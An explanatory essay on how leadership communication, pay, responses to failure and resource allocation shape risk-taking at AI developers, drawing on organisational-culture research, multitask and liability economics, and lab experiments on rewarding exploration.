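# How culture, incentives and leadership communication shape risk-taking at AI developers

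## What a risk posture is and what sets it

A company's risk posture is how readily it accepts a given kind of risk, as shown by its decisions. Risk posture matters most at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most of their risk management is still voluntary. Five of them appear often in the public record: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which makes Grok.

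A company's risk posture usually has to be inferred from its decisions because companies seldom write it down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, uses the related term "risk tolerance" for the level of risk an organisation will accept, and notes that AI developers often set it implicitly, through policies and practices. Some companies describe theirs in terms of marginal risk, meaning the danger a new model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. By this measure, a developer can accept more danger each time a rival releases something, while its managers still describe their caution in the same words.

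### Two risks under one word

"Risk-taking" usually covers two different things. One is the chance that a project fails, for example because a training run yields a mediocre model or nobody buys the product, in which case the company bears the loss. The other is external harm, which is damage to people outside the company. Bengio and colleagues give the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that the cost of developing the product does not reflect. They add that companies have even less reason to spend on prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

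A company can be timid about risking its own money and still be careless about harm to others. In an invented example, the managers of company A refuse to fund a new training method because a failed run would cost $200 million. In the same month, they release an update to their existing model before testers have finished checking whether it helps people build weapons, because a delay would reduce sales. Company B risks half its computing power on the untried method, and when the method works, its managers hold the finished model back for three months of tests. Most people would call company B the bolder of the two, even though only company A released a model before testing was finished.

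The distinction affects how to read almost any finding about innovation. Advice to tolerate failure makes good sense when the company bears the harm and learns from it, but much less sense when outsiders bear it. But a lawsuit or scandal can make an external harm hurt the company too. How often the law will do this is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report real uncertainty about whether existing liability rules suit AI, partly because it is difficult to trace a harm to a particular design choice.

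### Four levers

Leaders can change a risk posture mainly through what they say, whom they pay and promote, how they respond to failures, and where they put staff, working hours and compute (the chips and running time used for training and testing).

Leadership messages are easier to change than culture or incentives. A chief executive can announce a new priority in an afternoon, which is a reason to look for other evidence that the priority is real.

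Pay shapes risk-taking more slowly than leaders' statements do, but it works even when leaders say nothing. Rewarding a task that is easy to measure draws effort away from one that is hard to measure, which economists call the multitask problem. For example, a bonus for shipping features can draw an engineer's effort away from preventing harm, because a harm that never happened is very hard to measure. Convex pay, such as stock options, rises with gains more than it falls with losses, so it rewards gambling. Vesting, the schedule on which employees come to own promised shares, gives them a reason to stay until a certain date and possibly a reason not to make trouble before then.

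People who see how managers respond to a failure learn what to expect if they report one themselves. Psychologists use the term psychological safety for a team's shared belief that its members can admit errors or object without punishment.

The allocation of staff, compute and time determines what people can do, whatever their intentions. A safety team without compute cannot run its tests. Iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear, depends on staff having time to deal with those problems.

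The factors that set a risk posture can conflict. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies the study of past disasters to AI development and warns of a pattern in which performance targets reward releases and growth while safety review has no veto power. It illustrates this pattern by analogy with cases such as Boeing's 737 MAX and does not count how many AI companies fit it. The paper gives a good description of what to look for, but it is weak evidence that any particular developer works that way.

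### How leaders embed a culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known account of which levers matter most. *Organizational Culture* (Schein, 1990) defines culture as a pattern of basic assumptions that a group develops as it learns to cope with its surroundings and hold itself together. Because these assumptions have worked well enough for members to consider them valid, the group teaches them to newcomers as the correct way to perceive, think and feel.

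On this definition, a group's culture consists of what has worked for it in the past. Schein described how one norm might form. Someone in a group attacks the leader. The leader hits back, the others stay silent or approve, and the attacker apologises. The group has begun to acquire a norm against attacking the leader. If the pattern recurs, the norm can become a belief and then an assumption that nobody thinks to question. If the leader had responded differently, and kept doing so, a different norm would have formed. A leader's response the first time an engineer at a young AI company asks to postpone a launch could start a norm in the same way.

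Schein listed five "primary embedding mechanisms" by which leaders plant their assumptions:

- what they pay attention to, measure and control
- how they react to critical incidents and crises
- the example they deliberately set, and their coaching
- the criteria by which they hand out rewards and status
- the criteria by which they recruit, promote and expel people

The summary *Embedding Mechanisms* records that by 2010 he had added a sixth mechanism to his 1990 list, how leaders allocate resources. With that addition, his scheme directly covers three of the four levers. Leaders' messages can be primary mechanisms, such as a question the chief executive asks every week, or secondary ones, such as a published charter.

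Schein ranked formal statements of philosophy, creeds and charters last among his secondary mechanisms, below organisational structure, procedures, office design, and stories and legends. The ranking follows from his view that people learn what an organisation values by watching what happens to those who act on it. They can learn this from a promotion or a cancelled launch, but not from a charter. According to the 2010 summary, secondary mechanisms support an organisation's climate if they are consistent with the primary ones. A safety charter therefore helps mainly where managers already reward safety work.

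Schein held that a company can contain several subcultures, even conflicting ones, and that an organisation with frequent turnover or no common history may have no overarching culture. A safety team and a product team in the same young, fast-growing AI company may have learned different things. He also thought that founders lose some of their influence over the culture as other parts of the organisation gain their own experiences.

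What counts as having "worked" also matters. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, Schein and Schein (2016) treat the organisation's success as the main short-run test of whether leaders should press their beliefs on it, then ask how anyone should assess beliefs with long-range consequences. This leaves a serious gap for external harm, which may appear only after the organisation has succeeded. If a company cuts its testing short, the product sells, and outsiders are harmed two years later, its staff will already have learned that the shorter tests were fine.

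Schein's claim that rewards and reactions outweigh statements is plausible, but it needs evidence from elsewhere. He drew on what he called clinical work, the observations a consultant makes while helping a client, and he conceded that this method lacks the rigour of quantitative hypothesis testing. In 1990 he wrote that students of culture were still "seeking hypotheses rather than testing specific theoretical formulations". His scheme has since become standard teaching, and NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, presents it as a set of tools for strategic leaders, but this wide use does not test whether the ranking is correct.

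### Stated priorities, enacted priorities and what surveys can measure

A stated priority is what an organization says comes first, through its leaders and documents. An enacted priority is the goal employees see it choose when two conflict. The difference is visible only when goals conflict, such as when testers want two more weeks but the sales team has already promised a date. An organization can be more or less cautious in practice than it claims. For example, a laboratory may call for daring research but promote only people whose projects have never failed.

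Schein similarly distinguished espoused values, which an interviewer can ask about, from underlying assumptions, which members take for granted and mostly cannot put into words. Enacted priorities fall between the two, since employees can usually describe them when asked.

Kroll and colleagues recount how Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test with its own models and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The department then changed core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The bank's organisation chart would have reassured a reader that it had a risk department, but would not have shown how the department responded to the problem it found.

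AI developers state their priorities most elaborately in frontier safety frameworks, published policies on which capabilities a developer counts as dangerous and what it will do on reaching them. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI all had one by the end of 2025, and Bengio and colleagues compare the terms. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development at the "Critical" level until its safeguards met the standard for that level, and Meta's framework also required a stop at its critical level. Anthropic tied its security and deployment standards to a series of AI Safety Levels. Google defined critical capability levels with early-warning tests, and xAI set its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

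*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, with risk governance as one of four dimensions. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, asks for "allocation of appropriate resources" and "promotion of a healthy risk culture" under their own headings in a framework document that draws on the European Union's Code of Practice. Such grades and headings still concern what a company has written, and Bengio and colleagues report that outside checks on whether developers comply with their frameworks remain limited.

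Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in a company's daily work. It is easily confused with safety climate, which is employees' perception of how much safety counts where they work, usually measured by questionnaire. Researchers in hazardous industries have mostly studied climate, because questionnaires are quick and their scores can be compared between sites. Schein called climate "only a surface manifestation of culture" and doubted that surveys could reach anything deeper, since whoever writes the questions has already decided which dimensions matter. That objection seems too strong if researchers want to learn whether employees expect punishment for raising a concern, because researchers can ask them directly, but it has more force if they want to explain why employees expect it.

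Kroll and colleagues, following the sociologist Susan Silbey, warn managers against treating culture as an operating system that a company can install. They argue that permission to object changes little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat certain objections as decisive. They cite experiments in which assigned devil's advocates had limited effect when their dissent was not authentic or when colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise.

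### How much evidence stands behind the claim

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.), the nearest thing the field has to an official summary of research, covers this subject in a short passage. It states that organisational culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management "in various ways", and that leadership commitment and incentive structures are often relevant to how policies operate in practice. It also mentions internal decision panels, advisory committees, trusts and ethics boards as possible means of oversight.

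The references provide limited support. The statement about culture and incentives has one reference, an interview study, and the sentence about leadership commitment has none. The references for the remarks on boards and committees are a transparency report that Microsoft wrote about itself, a paper on how to design an AI ethics board, and two reports from a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience.

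For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 who worked on what the industry calls responsible AI, chiefly fairness and accountability in products. Fourteen worked on their initiatives alone, and eleven volunteered on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance evaluations. Companies acted mostly under outside pressure, above all from catastrophic media coverage. In several cases, managers set up a full-time team only after volunteers, sometimes at risk to their own careers, had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release. Rakova and colleagues concluded that individual and team incentives were commonly misaligned with the organisation's mission statement.

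These interviews are direct testimony that companies that build or use AI act on different priorities from the ones they state, and they show how pay and promotion maintain that gap. They cannot show how common the problem is, because the study recruited participants through personal contacts and other participants, and included only people already doing responsible-AI work, who may notice neglect of it more than their colleagues do. The study examined bias in products, years before the frontier safety frameworks, and had no comparison group. It also did not measure whether different incentives led to different releases, so it supports only a general claim about how incentives affect risk-taking.

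Stronger evidence on cause has to come from outside AI. Randomised experiments identify causes best, because when researchers assign a pay scheme or a leader's message at random, a difference in risk-taking between the groups is hard to attribute to anything else. However, the stakes are often small and the participants seldom run companies. Company records are the next best source, particularly where a change in law or accounting altered pay at some firms but not at similar ones. Safety surveys cover real workplaces but mostly yield correlations, and a site's low accident rate may be the cause of its good safety climate scores. Accident inquiries trace how a decision went wrong in far more detail than surveys do, but investigators already know the outcome, and companies with the same habits that avoided an accident by luck are rarely investigated. Economic models contain no observations.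 Economists use them to work out what a self-interested employee would do under a given contract, which clarifies what the data should show if the theory is right.

The evidence on AI developers is mainly testimony from current and former staff and what the companies publish. It is the most direct evidence available, but the least useful for separating causes. A company that neglects safety work may also be short of money, under pressure from a rival, or run by people who sincerely think the danger is small, and an outsider reading a resignation letter can rarely tell which of these explains the neglect.

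## Models of how rewards change risk-taking

Rakova and colleagues interviewed people whose companies wanted responsible AI, but many of the interviewees struggled to get credit for working on it. *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), by Steven Kerr, a management researcher at Ohio State University, describes the same mismatch in armies, hospitals, universities and firms.

American soldiers in the Second World War went home when their side had won, but those in Vietnam went home when their tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war. A soldier in Vietnam therefore had more reason to stay out of danger and less reason to try to win. Doctors risk a lawsuit if they miss a disease but seldom if they treat a healthy patient, and they collect a fee for the treatment. Universities hope for good teaching but promote people for their publications.

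Kerr describes an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay claims accurately. Managers measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but while underpaid customers wrote in, overpaid customers mostly kept quiet. Clerks also had a separate target of paying claims within two days, which was harder to meet if they asked a doctor to clarify an ambiguous claim. New clerks soon learned an informal rule to pay when in doubt, because managers could see delays and underpayments but could hardly see the resulting overpayments.

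Kerr argued that people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often neglecting everything else. He gave four reasons why managers reward the wrong activity. They like criteria they can count, they notice conspicuous behaviour more than quiet help, and they sometimes put fairness or morality ahead of results. The fourth reason is that some are hypocrites who are already getting the behaviour they want. "Folly" doesn't fit this last case, because the rewards are working as intended. A company that praises safety but rewards launches may have made a mistake, or its managers may prefer launches and praise safety because it is convenient.

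Kerr's paper is limited as evidence because he chose cases that fit his argument. He did not look for organisations where people did B without being rewarded for it, though many professors teach well, and he could not show what would have happened under different rewards. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues in reply that organisations, including those Kerr criticised, often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do it. For example, a police department's working goals may require practical activities such as social work. By the same logic, an AI developer could deliberately pay its product team for speed because a separate team has the job of stopping bad releases, but whether this is wise depends on whether that team can stop them.

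According to *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), much of the research on accounting and management control after Kerr took "reward system" to mean only incentive pay, and neglected the other ways companies influence behaviour. Kerr's own examples of rewards include going home from a war and avoiding a lawsuit, so the narrower meaning probably didn't come from him.

### When only one of two tasks can be measured

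Kerr did not say how strong a reward has to be before it crowds out unrewarded work, or whether an appeal to conscience could offset it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, supplied the standard model for studying both questions. They began with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test, so they preferred a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests were accurate and teachers responded strongly to money.

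A small version of the model shows why. An engineer divides her effort between speed, s, and safety, q. Her employer can count launches but cannot see the harms she prevents, so it pays a bonus b for each unit of speed and nothing for safety. She cares about safety anyway, with weight m. Her effort costs her

½(s² + q²) + g·s·q

where g measures how far the two tasks compete. If g is 0, working on one does not make the other any harder. As g approaches 1, they draw on the same hours and the same attention. She chooses s and q to make this as large as possible:

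b·s + m·q − ½(s² + q²) − g·s·q

At her best choice, a little more of either task brings her exactly what it costs. For speed this means b = s + g·q, and for safety m = q + g·s. Solving the two equations together gives

q = (m − g·b)/(1 − g²) and s = (b − g·m)/(1 − g²)

If the formula for q gives a negative number, she does no safety work at all and sets s equal to b. With g at 0.5, three cases look like this:

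| | Bonus b | Concern m | Safety effort q | Speed effort s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After a speech about safety | 1 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| After a cut in the bonus | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the model's starting case, the engineer cares about safety but puts no effort into it, so someone watching her work would conclude that she was indifferent. If a speech by the chief executive raises her concern by a fifth, she puts a little effort into safety. Cutting her bonus instead leads her to put in three times as much, without changing how much she cares about safety.

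The table compares a large bonus cut with a speech that is assumed to have a small effect, so it does not show that changing pay always works better than giving speeches. Per unit, m affects q more than b does, by a factor of 1/g, which is 2 here. The bonus cut also reduces the company's speed by four-fifths. If a leader could raise m to 0.8 and leave the bonus at 1, safety effort would again be 0.4, but speed would fall only to 0.8, which a company would much prefer. The model does not determine whether any speech could raise m that far and keep it there.

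The threshold is a firmer result. While m is below g·b, extra concern for safety does not increase safety effort. Suppose a speech raises a second engineer's m from 0.3 to 0.4. With the bonus at 1, her safety effort stays at zero. With the bonus at 0.4, it doubles from 0.13 to 0.27. In this model, a message about safety works better once managers have reduced the reward for ignoring it. A leader who gives the speech without cutting the bonus may wrongly conclude that the staff do not care.

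A message has more effect relative to a cut in pay when the tasks hardly compete. With g at 0, q equals m, so the message helps and the cut in pay does nothing for safety. In some work g may even be negative. Good automated tests, for example, can make an engineer both faster and safer, and then a bonus for speed increases safety effort and cutting it would be a mistake. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same point about teaching. If drilling basic skills made higher-order thinking easier to teach, the case for rewarding test scores would be stronger. A message can also change behaviour without affecting anyone's conscience, if staff take it as news about whom managers will promote next year. It then works as an expected reward, and will probably stop working if the promotions do not follow.

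The model also gives the best bonus for the employer. Suppose a unit of speed is worth V to the company and a unit of safety is worth W. If the engineer doesn't mind uncertain pay and does some safety work, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula reduces here to b = V − g·W. If V is 1 and W is 1.2, the company should set the bonus at 0.4. But W includes only the value of safety to the company. If two-thirds of the benefit goes to outsiders who never pay for it, W is only 0.4, the best bonus for the company is 0.8, and safety effort falls from 0.4 to 0.13. A company that fully understood the multitask problem would still choose the higher bonus.

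Holmstrom and Milgrom's main case is harsher than this example. They assume that how hard people find their work depends only on the total attention they give it, not on how they divide that attention between tasks. They also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and will put in that much effort for a fixed wage and divide it as the employer asks. In their example, a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can check whether he finishes on time but cannot measure his attention to detail, and the job is worthless if he neglects detail. Any reward for punctuality then draws all of his attention away from detail, so the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. This result depends on the builder being willing to do a decent job without a bonus. If he would do no work without one, a fixed wage would get the owner nothing.

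Besides cutting the bonus, Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the jobs. In their model, an employer with two identical workers and many tasks should give one worker the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with stronger incentives for the second worker. This supports having a separate safety team on steady pay, but it assumes that the tasks can be separated and that neither worker can undo what the other does. A product team with a bonus for launches has a strong incentive to dispute whether a safety team's test result matters, so Kroll and colleagues' warning about safety reviewers without a veto applies directly.

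Employers can also prohibit certain actions. Holmstrom and Milgrom analyse rules against private business during working hours and find that such rules should be strictest where good work is hardest to measure and reward. They see bureaucracies' rigid rules as a reasonable response to poor measurement. By analogy, a company that cannot pay employees for preventing harm can still forbid launches before a specified test has finished. It is easier to check whether a test has finished than how carefully someone thought about its results.

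The evidence cited for the theory concerns which contracts companies choose. Makers of electronic components were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where an individual's sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically had no explicit incentive. These patterns fit the theory, but they do not show that changing people's pay changed how much care they took.

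Some of the model's assumptions matter especially at an AI company. It assumes that the engineer makes a single choice, on her own, about one period. Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, so it fits poorly with a share grant that may be worth a great deal in five years. The model also holds m fixed when b changes. If a large bonus for launches persuades staff that decent colleagues care about launches, m falls as b rises, and the bonus does more damage than the formula predicts.

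### Pay that rewards a gamble

The multitask problem is about how people divide their effort among tasks. How pay varies with results can also change which risks people want to take, even if they work equally hard on every project.

Suppose a manager has to choose between two projects. One will certainly make the company worth 100. The other has an equal chance of making it worth 0 or 180, which is 90 on average. A manager who owns shares and cares only about the average result prefers the safe project. Suppose he instead holds a stock option with a strike price of 100, which is the right to buy the company's stock at a price that values the whole company at 100. If the company is worth 100 or less, the option is worth nothing. If it is worth 180, the option pays 80. The gamble is therefore worth 40 to him on average, and the safe project is worth nothing. He would even prefer a gamble with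 an equal chance of 0 or 110 to the safe project, because it gives him a chance at 10, although it would make the company worth only 55 on average.

This is an extreme case of convex pay, and the result depends heavily on the strike price. With a strike price of 10, the option pays 90 on the safe project and an average of 85 on the gamble, so the manager prefers the safe project, as a shareholder would. Above a strike price of 20, the manager prefers the gamble. An early employee whose options have already gained a great deal may therefore be cautious about losing that gain, while a recent recruit whose strike price is today's share price has little to lose. Knowing that a company pays in options is not enough to predict how its staff will behave.

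Companies have a legitimate reason to reward executives for taking risks. An executive's salary, savings and reputation may all depend on one company, so he may turn down gambles that shareholders with many other investments would want him to take. Ingolf Dittmann, Ko-Chia Yu and Dan Zhang argue that chief executives therefore take too few risks unless they have enough incentive to take them, according to Review of Finance's summary of their work, *How Important Are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* The summary also describes earlier research in which options suit executives who feel losses more keenly than gains, because options limit their losses.

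In all these models, the company's owners bear the gains and losses. If convex pay makes a manager reckless with their money, they can pay him in ordinary shares instead, which will bring his choices closer to theirs, but this doesn't help anyone outside the company.

### Losses that stop at the company's door

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested. Their own position therefore resembles the option in the last example, and outsiders bear any further losses.

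Consider a company worth 500 that is deciding whether to launch a product. With probability 99% the launch gains 10. With probability 1% it causes damage of 2,000 to people outside the company. If that happens, the victims can take everything the company has, which leaves them short by 1,500. The shareholders expect

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = +4.9

and society as a whole expects

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 2,000 = −10.1

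The shareholders want the launch even if a court is certain to find the company liable. They would be indifferent only if the company were worth 990. A manager whose pay tracked the share price perfectly would want the launch too, so aligning managers with shareholders, which solved the problem with options, makes the harmful choice more likely here.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) is the standard treatment of this issue. It analyses accidents caused by people or firms whose assets are smaller than the harm they do. Lawyers call such defendants "judgment proof" because a judgment against them cannot be collected in full. The model covers both whether a firm acts and how carefully it does so. Suppose the same company could run a test that costs 6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The test would reduce expected damage by 18, three times its cost, so society would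 benefit from it. But it would reduce the shareholders' expected loss by only 4.5, less than its cost, so they would skip it.

The calculation assumes that victims always win. If they can prove what caused the damage only 40% of the time, the owners of a company worth 2,000 expect to pay 8 instead of 20, and the launch looks profitable again at +1.9. Bengio and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace an AI system's harm to a design choice, and this difficulty therefore matters even for companies that could afford to pay. The example also leaves out rivals. In models of a race between developers, rivals can give a company more to lose by waiting.

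Lawmakers can require a company to hold enough assets to pay for the damage it might do, or to insure against it. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such requirements can improve firms' decisions about whether to engage in a dangerous activity and their efforts to make it safer, but may also keep out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed in. Insurance encourages care when the insurer can observe it, but can weaken the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot. In the running example, an insurer that could verify the test would charge about 2 for full cover, and the launch would still be worthwhile after the company paid 2 for insurance and 6 for the test. An insurer that could not verify the test would expect the company to skip it and would charge about 20, so the company would not launch, even though launching with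 the test would have been worthwhile.

In this model, a chief executive's statement about safety would change little, because the shareholders already understand the odds and can measure everything easily. A founder who cares about outsiders could still refuse the launch, but would be giving up 4.9 of expected value on behalf of owners who may not share the concern. Who controls the company, and whether its rules allow directors to make that sacrifice, therefore matters more than how well the statement is worded.

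### Why people who explore need protection from early failure

Companies also complain of too little risk-taking, with staff who will not try anything new however often leaders ask them to. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this problem with an employee who works for two periods, each ending in success or failure. In each period he can shirk, use a familiar method with a known chance of success, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the familiar one. But if it does succeed, everyone learns that it is probably better, and the employee can use it again. The employer sees the results but not which method produced them.

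In an invented example, an engineer makes one attempt a year for two years. Her familiar method works half the time, while a new one has a 35% chance of always working and a 65% chance of never working. If she uses the familiar method both years, she can expect 1 success. If she tries the new method in the first year and goes back to the familiar one if it fails, she has a 35% chance of 2 successes and a 65% chance of a path that averages half a success, for an expected total of 1.025. Trying the new method is therefore slightly better for the company, and also for the engineer if the company pays her a bonus for each success.

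If the managers fire anyone whose first year is a failure, she expects 0.75 of a bonus from the familiar method: 0.5 from the first year and 0.25 from the second, which she reaches only half the time. She expects 0.70 from the new method, so she will choose the familiar one. This gap of 0.05 counts only lost bonuses. If being fired also costs her the equivalent of five bonuses in lost salary and reputation, the new method's extra 15 percentage points of failure widen the gap to 0.80 of a bonus. To change her choice, a chief executive who urges her to be bold would have to make her value boldness that much for its own sake. If leaders call for innovation but punish failure, a sensible employee will be cautious even if she agrees with them.

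Manso's model also includes the effort each method takes, and he uses it to work out the cheapest contract that gets an employee to explore. Unlike an ordinary bonus scheme, this contract pays nothing for a success in the first period alone, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one. It pays for two successes in a row and for a success that follows a failure. An employee who fails and then succeeds therefore earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

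In some cases the employer should even pay for the first failure, because failure can be evidence that the employee explored. In the example, a first-year failure is 1.3 times as likely with the new method as with the familiar one, and two successes are 1.4 times as likely, so two successes are better evidence of exploration and the employer should reward those instead. If the new method were much less likely to succeed, failure would be the better evidence. Paying for failure also tempts employees to do nothing, so Manso's contract combines it with a larger reward for later success.

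In the model, the threat of dismissal helps when the main danger is that employees will shirk, but hurts when the main danger is that they will fall back on the familiar method. In the second case, the employer may do best by promising to keep employees on even when firing them would look sensible at the time. Exploration also requires the employer to tell employees how the first attempt went, since they cannot change course if they do not know that it failed.

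All of this depends on promises that the employer may later want to break. Manso shows that a series of short-term contracts is always worse than a long-term contract at motivating exploration, and cannot motivate it at all if the new method takes enough extra effort. For executives, he suggests severance pay and stock options with long vesting periods, with the strike price lowered after a bad start. For ordinary employees, there may be no reliable measure of long-term success to write into a contract. In that case, he treats a culture that tolerates early failure as an unwritten promise, backed by the company's reputation for keeping it rather than by a court.

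This is a more specific account of leaders' words than the weight m in the multitask example. A leader who says "we tolerate failure" is promising how people who fail will be treated, and staff can compare that promise with what happened to the last person who failed. The account also fits Schein's view that people learn from how leaders react to a crisis.

Manso cites a case that shows how hard it is to believe a promise to tolerate failure. Bank of America set aside 25 branches to test new products and services, and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. In the first year, only 10% of the team's experiments failed. The team's leader explained that with too many failures "we just won't be accepted", and the bank's executives considered raising the target to 40%. The leader's explanation suggests that the written target did not outweigh the team's expectations about how the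 rest of the bank would judge them, although the team may simply have had good ideas.

Economists have since tested parts of the theory. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, a laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso, supported it. Manso says that how much practices such as severance pay actually contribute to innovation is an empirical question.

### When the failure hurts someone else

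Manso's model includes only an employer and an employee, so his advice to tolerate early failure doesn't account for harm to anyone else.

Suppose each success in the example is worth 100 to the company, so that trying the new method adds 2.5 to its expected earnings over the two years. Suppose also that when the new method fails, it does damage worth 4, or 4% of the value of a success, to people outside the company. Since it fails 65% of the time, the expected damage is 2.6, which is more than the company's expected gain. Exploring would then harm society on balance, even though it still benefits the company, and a pay scheme designed to make the engineer take more risks would make things worse.

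Outsiders can also gain from exploration. Manso notes, following the economist Richard Nelson, that people who discover something useful seldom capture all of its value, because others copy it. Companies left to themselves may therefore explore too little. Partly for this reason, he favours bankruptcy laws that let failed entrepreneurs keep some of their property and start again.

Manso values rules that protect people from bearing the full loss when they fail, because the protection encourages them to try new things. In Shavell's model, however, a limit on what people can lose makes them careless. The difference lies mostly in who bears the rest of the loss. A bank that lends to an entrepreneur knows that she may fail, and can charge more interest or refuse the loan. A stranger injured by her product never agreed to the risk and was not paid to take it. Limiting what she owes her creditors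 is therefore much easier to defend than limiting what she owes the people her product injures.

A company can distinguish between its own failures in a similar way. If managers punish researchers for a failed training run, or for a new safety technique that doesn't work in the laboratory, researchers will try fewer new things, including ways to make systems safer. But rewarding a failed release that exposed the public to an untested danger would encourage employees to take risks with other people's safety.

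Even then, punishment after the fact is an imperfect answer. Exploration is useful only if people find out what failed, and an engineer who expects to lose her job over a harmful release has a reason not to look for the harm or report it. A company can apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about rules by being strict beforehand about which experiments may reach the public, while being lenient afterwards towards people who report that a permitted one has gone wrong. These policies do not conflict, because the first governs the decision to take a risk and the second governs reporting what happened. The company can still punish an executive who overrode the rule.

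Iterative deployment is a hard case for this distinction. A developer that releases a system in steps is exploring in Manso's sense, since it tries something, sees what fails and adjusts. But some of the early failures affect users and third parties. The practice makes most sense when each step can do only limited harm and the developer learns of that harm before taking the next step.

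## Experiments on pay, failure and leaders' messages

Manso's model predicts that people will try more new things if they are not penalised for early failure and are rewarded for later success. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso tested this on volunteers in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Each volunteer ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location and the lemonade's sugar content, lemon content, colour and price. In a letter, the stand's fictional previous manager recommended a recipe that had worked in the business district, but admitted that he or she had never tried another location. The school was a better location, but customers there wanted sweeter and cheaper lemonade, so a player who moved the stand without changing the recipe or price earned less at first.

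Ederer and Manso randomly assigned the players to five pay schemes. One group earned a fixed wage. Another kept half the profits from all 20 rounds, which is ordinary performance pay. A third kept half the profits from the last ten rounds only, so low profits in the first ten did not reduce their pay. The other two groups were paid like the third, but their game would end after ten rounds if the stand had made less than 800 francs (the game's currency, worth one cent each). One of these groups would receive 250 francs in severance pay if that happened.

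| Pay scheme | Players | Rounds 1–10 spent away from the business district | Players at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with threat of dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Half of later profits, with threat and severance pay | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Players on the tolerant scheme explored most and found the best location most often. Their stands also made the most money, averaging 111 francs a round, compared with 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for ordinary performance pay. The players themselves, however, took home less than players in either other group. Players on the fixed wage had nothing to lose by exploring, but they explored less carefully than those on the tolerant scheme. Only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with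 82% on the tolerant scheme.

The threat of dismissal reduced exploration to about the level under ordinary performance pay, cancelling most of the benefit of the tolerant scheme. Severance pay restored some of that benefit. The evidence for severance pay is weaker than it looks in the table, because the last column leaves out players whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso counted everyone's choices after ten rounds, the effect of severance pay on finding the school could easily have been due to chance. They also set the 800-franc target low enough for players to reach it without leaving the business district. If only innovators could have reached the target, the threat of dismissal might have increased exploration.

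A pay scheme can also work as a message. Players who earn nothing from the early rounds may conclude that the experimenters want them to explore, or know that exploring will be profitable. To rule this out, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 players both the tolerant scheme and ordinary performance pay, then had each player roll a die to determine which one applied. Random assignment removed the hint, yet 69% of those who rolled the tolerant scheme finished at the school, against 39% of the others. The pay itself therefore changed behaviour. Real companies don't assign bonus plans at random, so a new plan changes both what employees earn and what they think their managers want.

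Tolerating failure can reduce an employer's earnings when the new idea is probably bad. In a second experiment, 30 people at the University of California, Los Angeles chose between a mountain that yielded gold half the time and one that yielded gold either always or never. When the uncertain mountain had a 35% chance of always yielding gold, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the tolerant scheme and 9 did under ordinary performance pay. Ederer and Manso calculated that an employer using ordinary performance pay would have to give up 27% of the gold, instead of 10%, to make exploring worthwhile for a player who did not mind risk. When the chance was only 5%, the employer earned 59 nuggets under the tolerant scheme and 76 under ordinary performance pay. Because the tolerant scheme paid nothing in the first period and the uncertain mountain was hardly worth trying, 17 players sat that period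 out.

These results come from sessions of about an hour in which people playing the lemonade game earned $24 on average. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, Jiang and Li, 2026) is a registered plan to repeat the lemonade experiment on a larger scale, with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed the trial as ongoing in March 2026.

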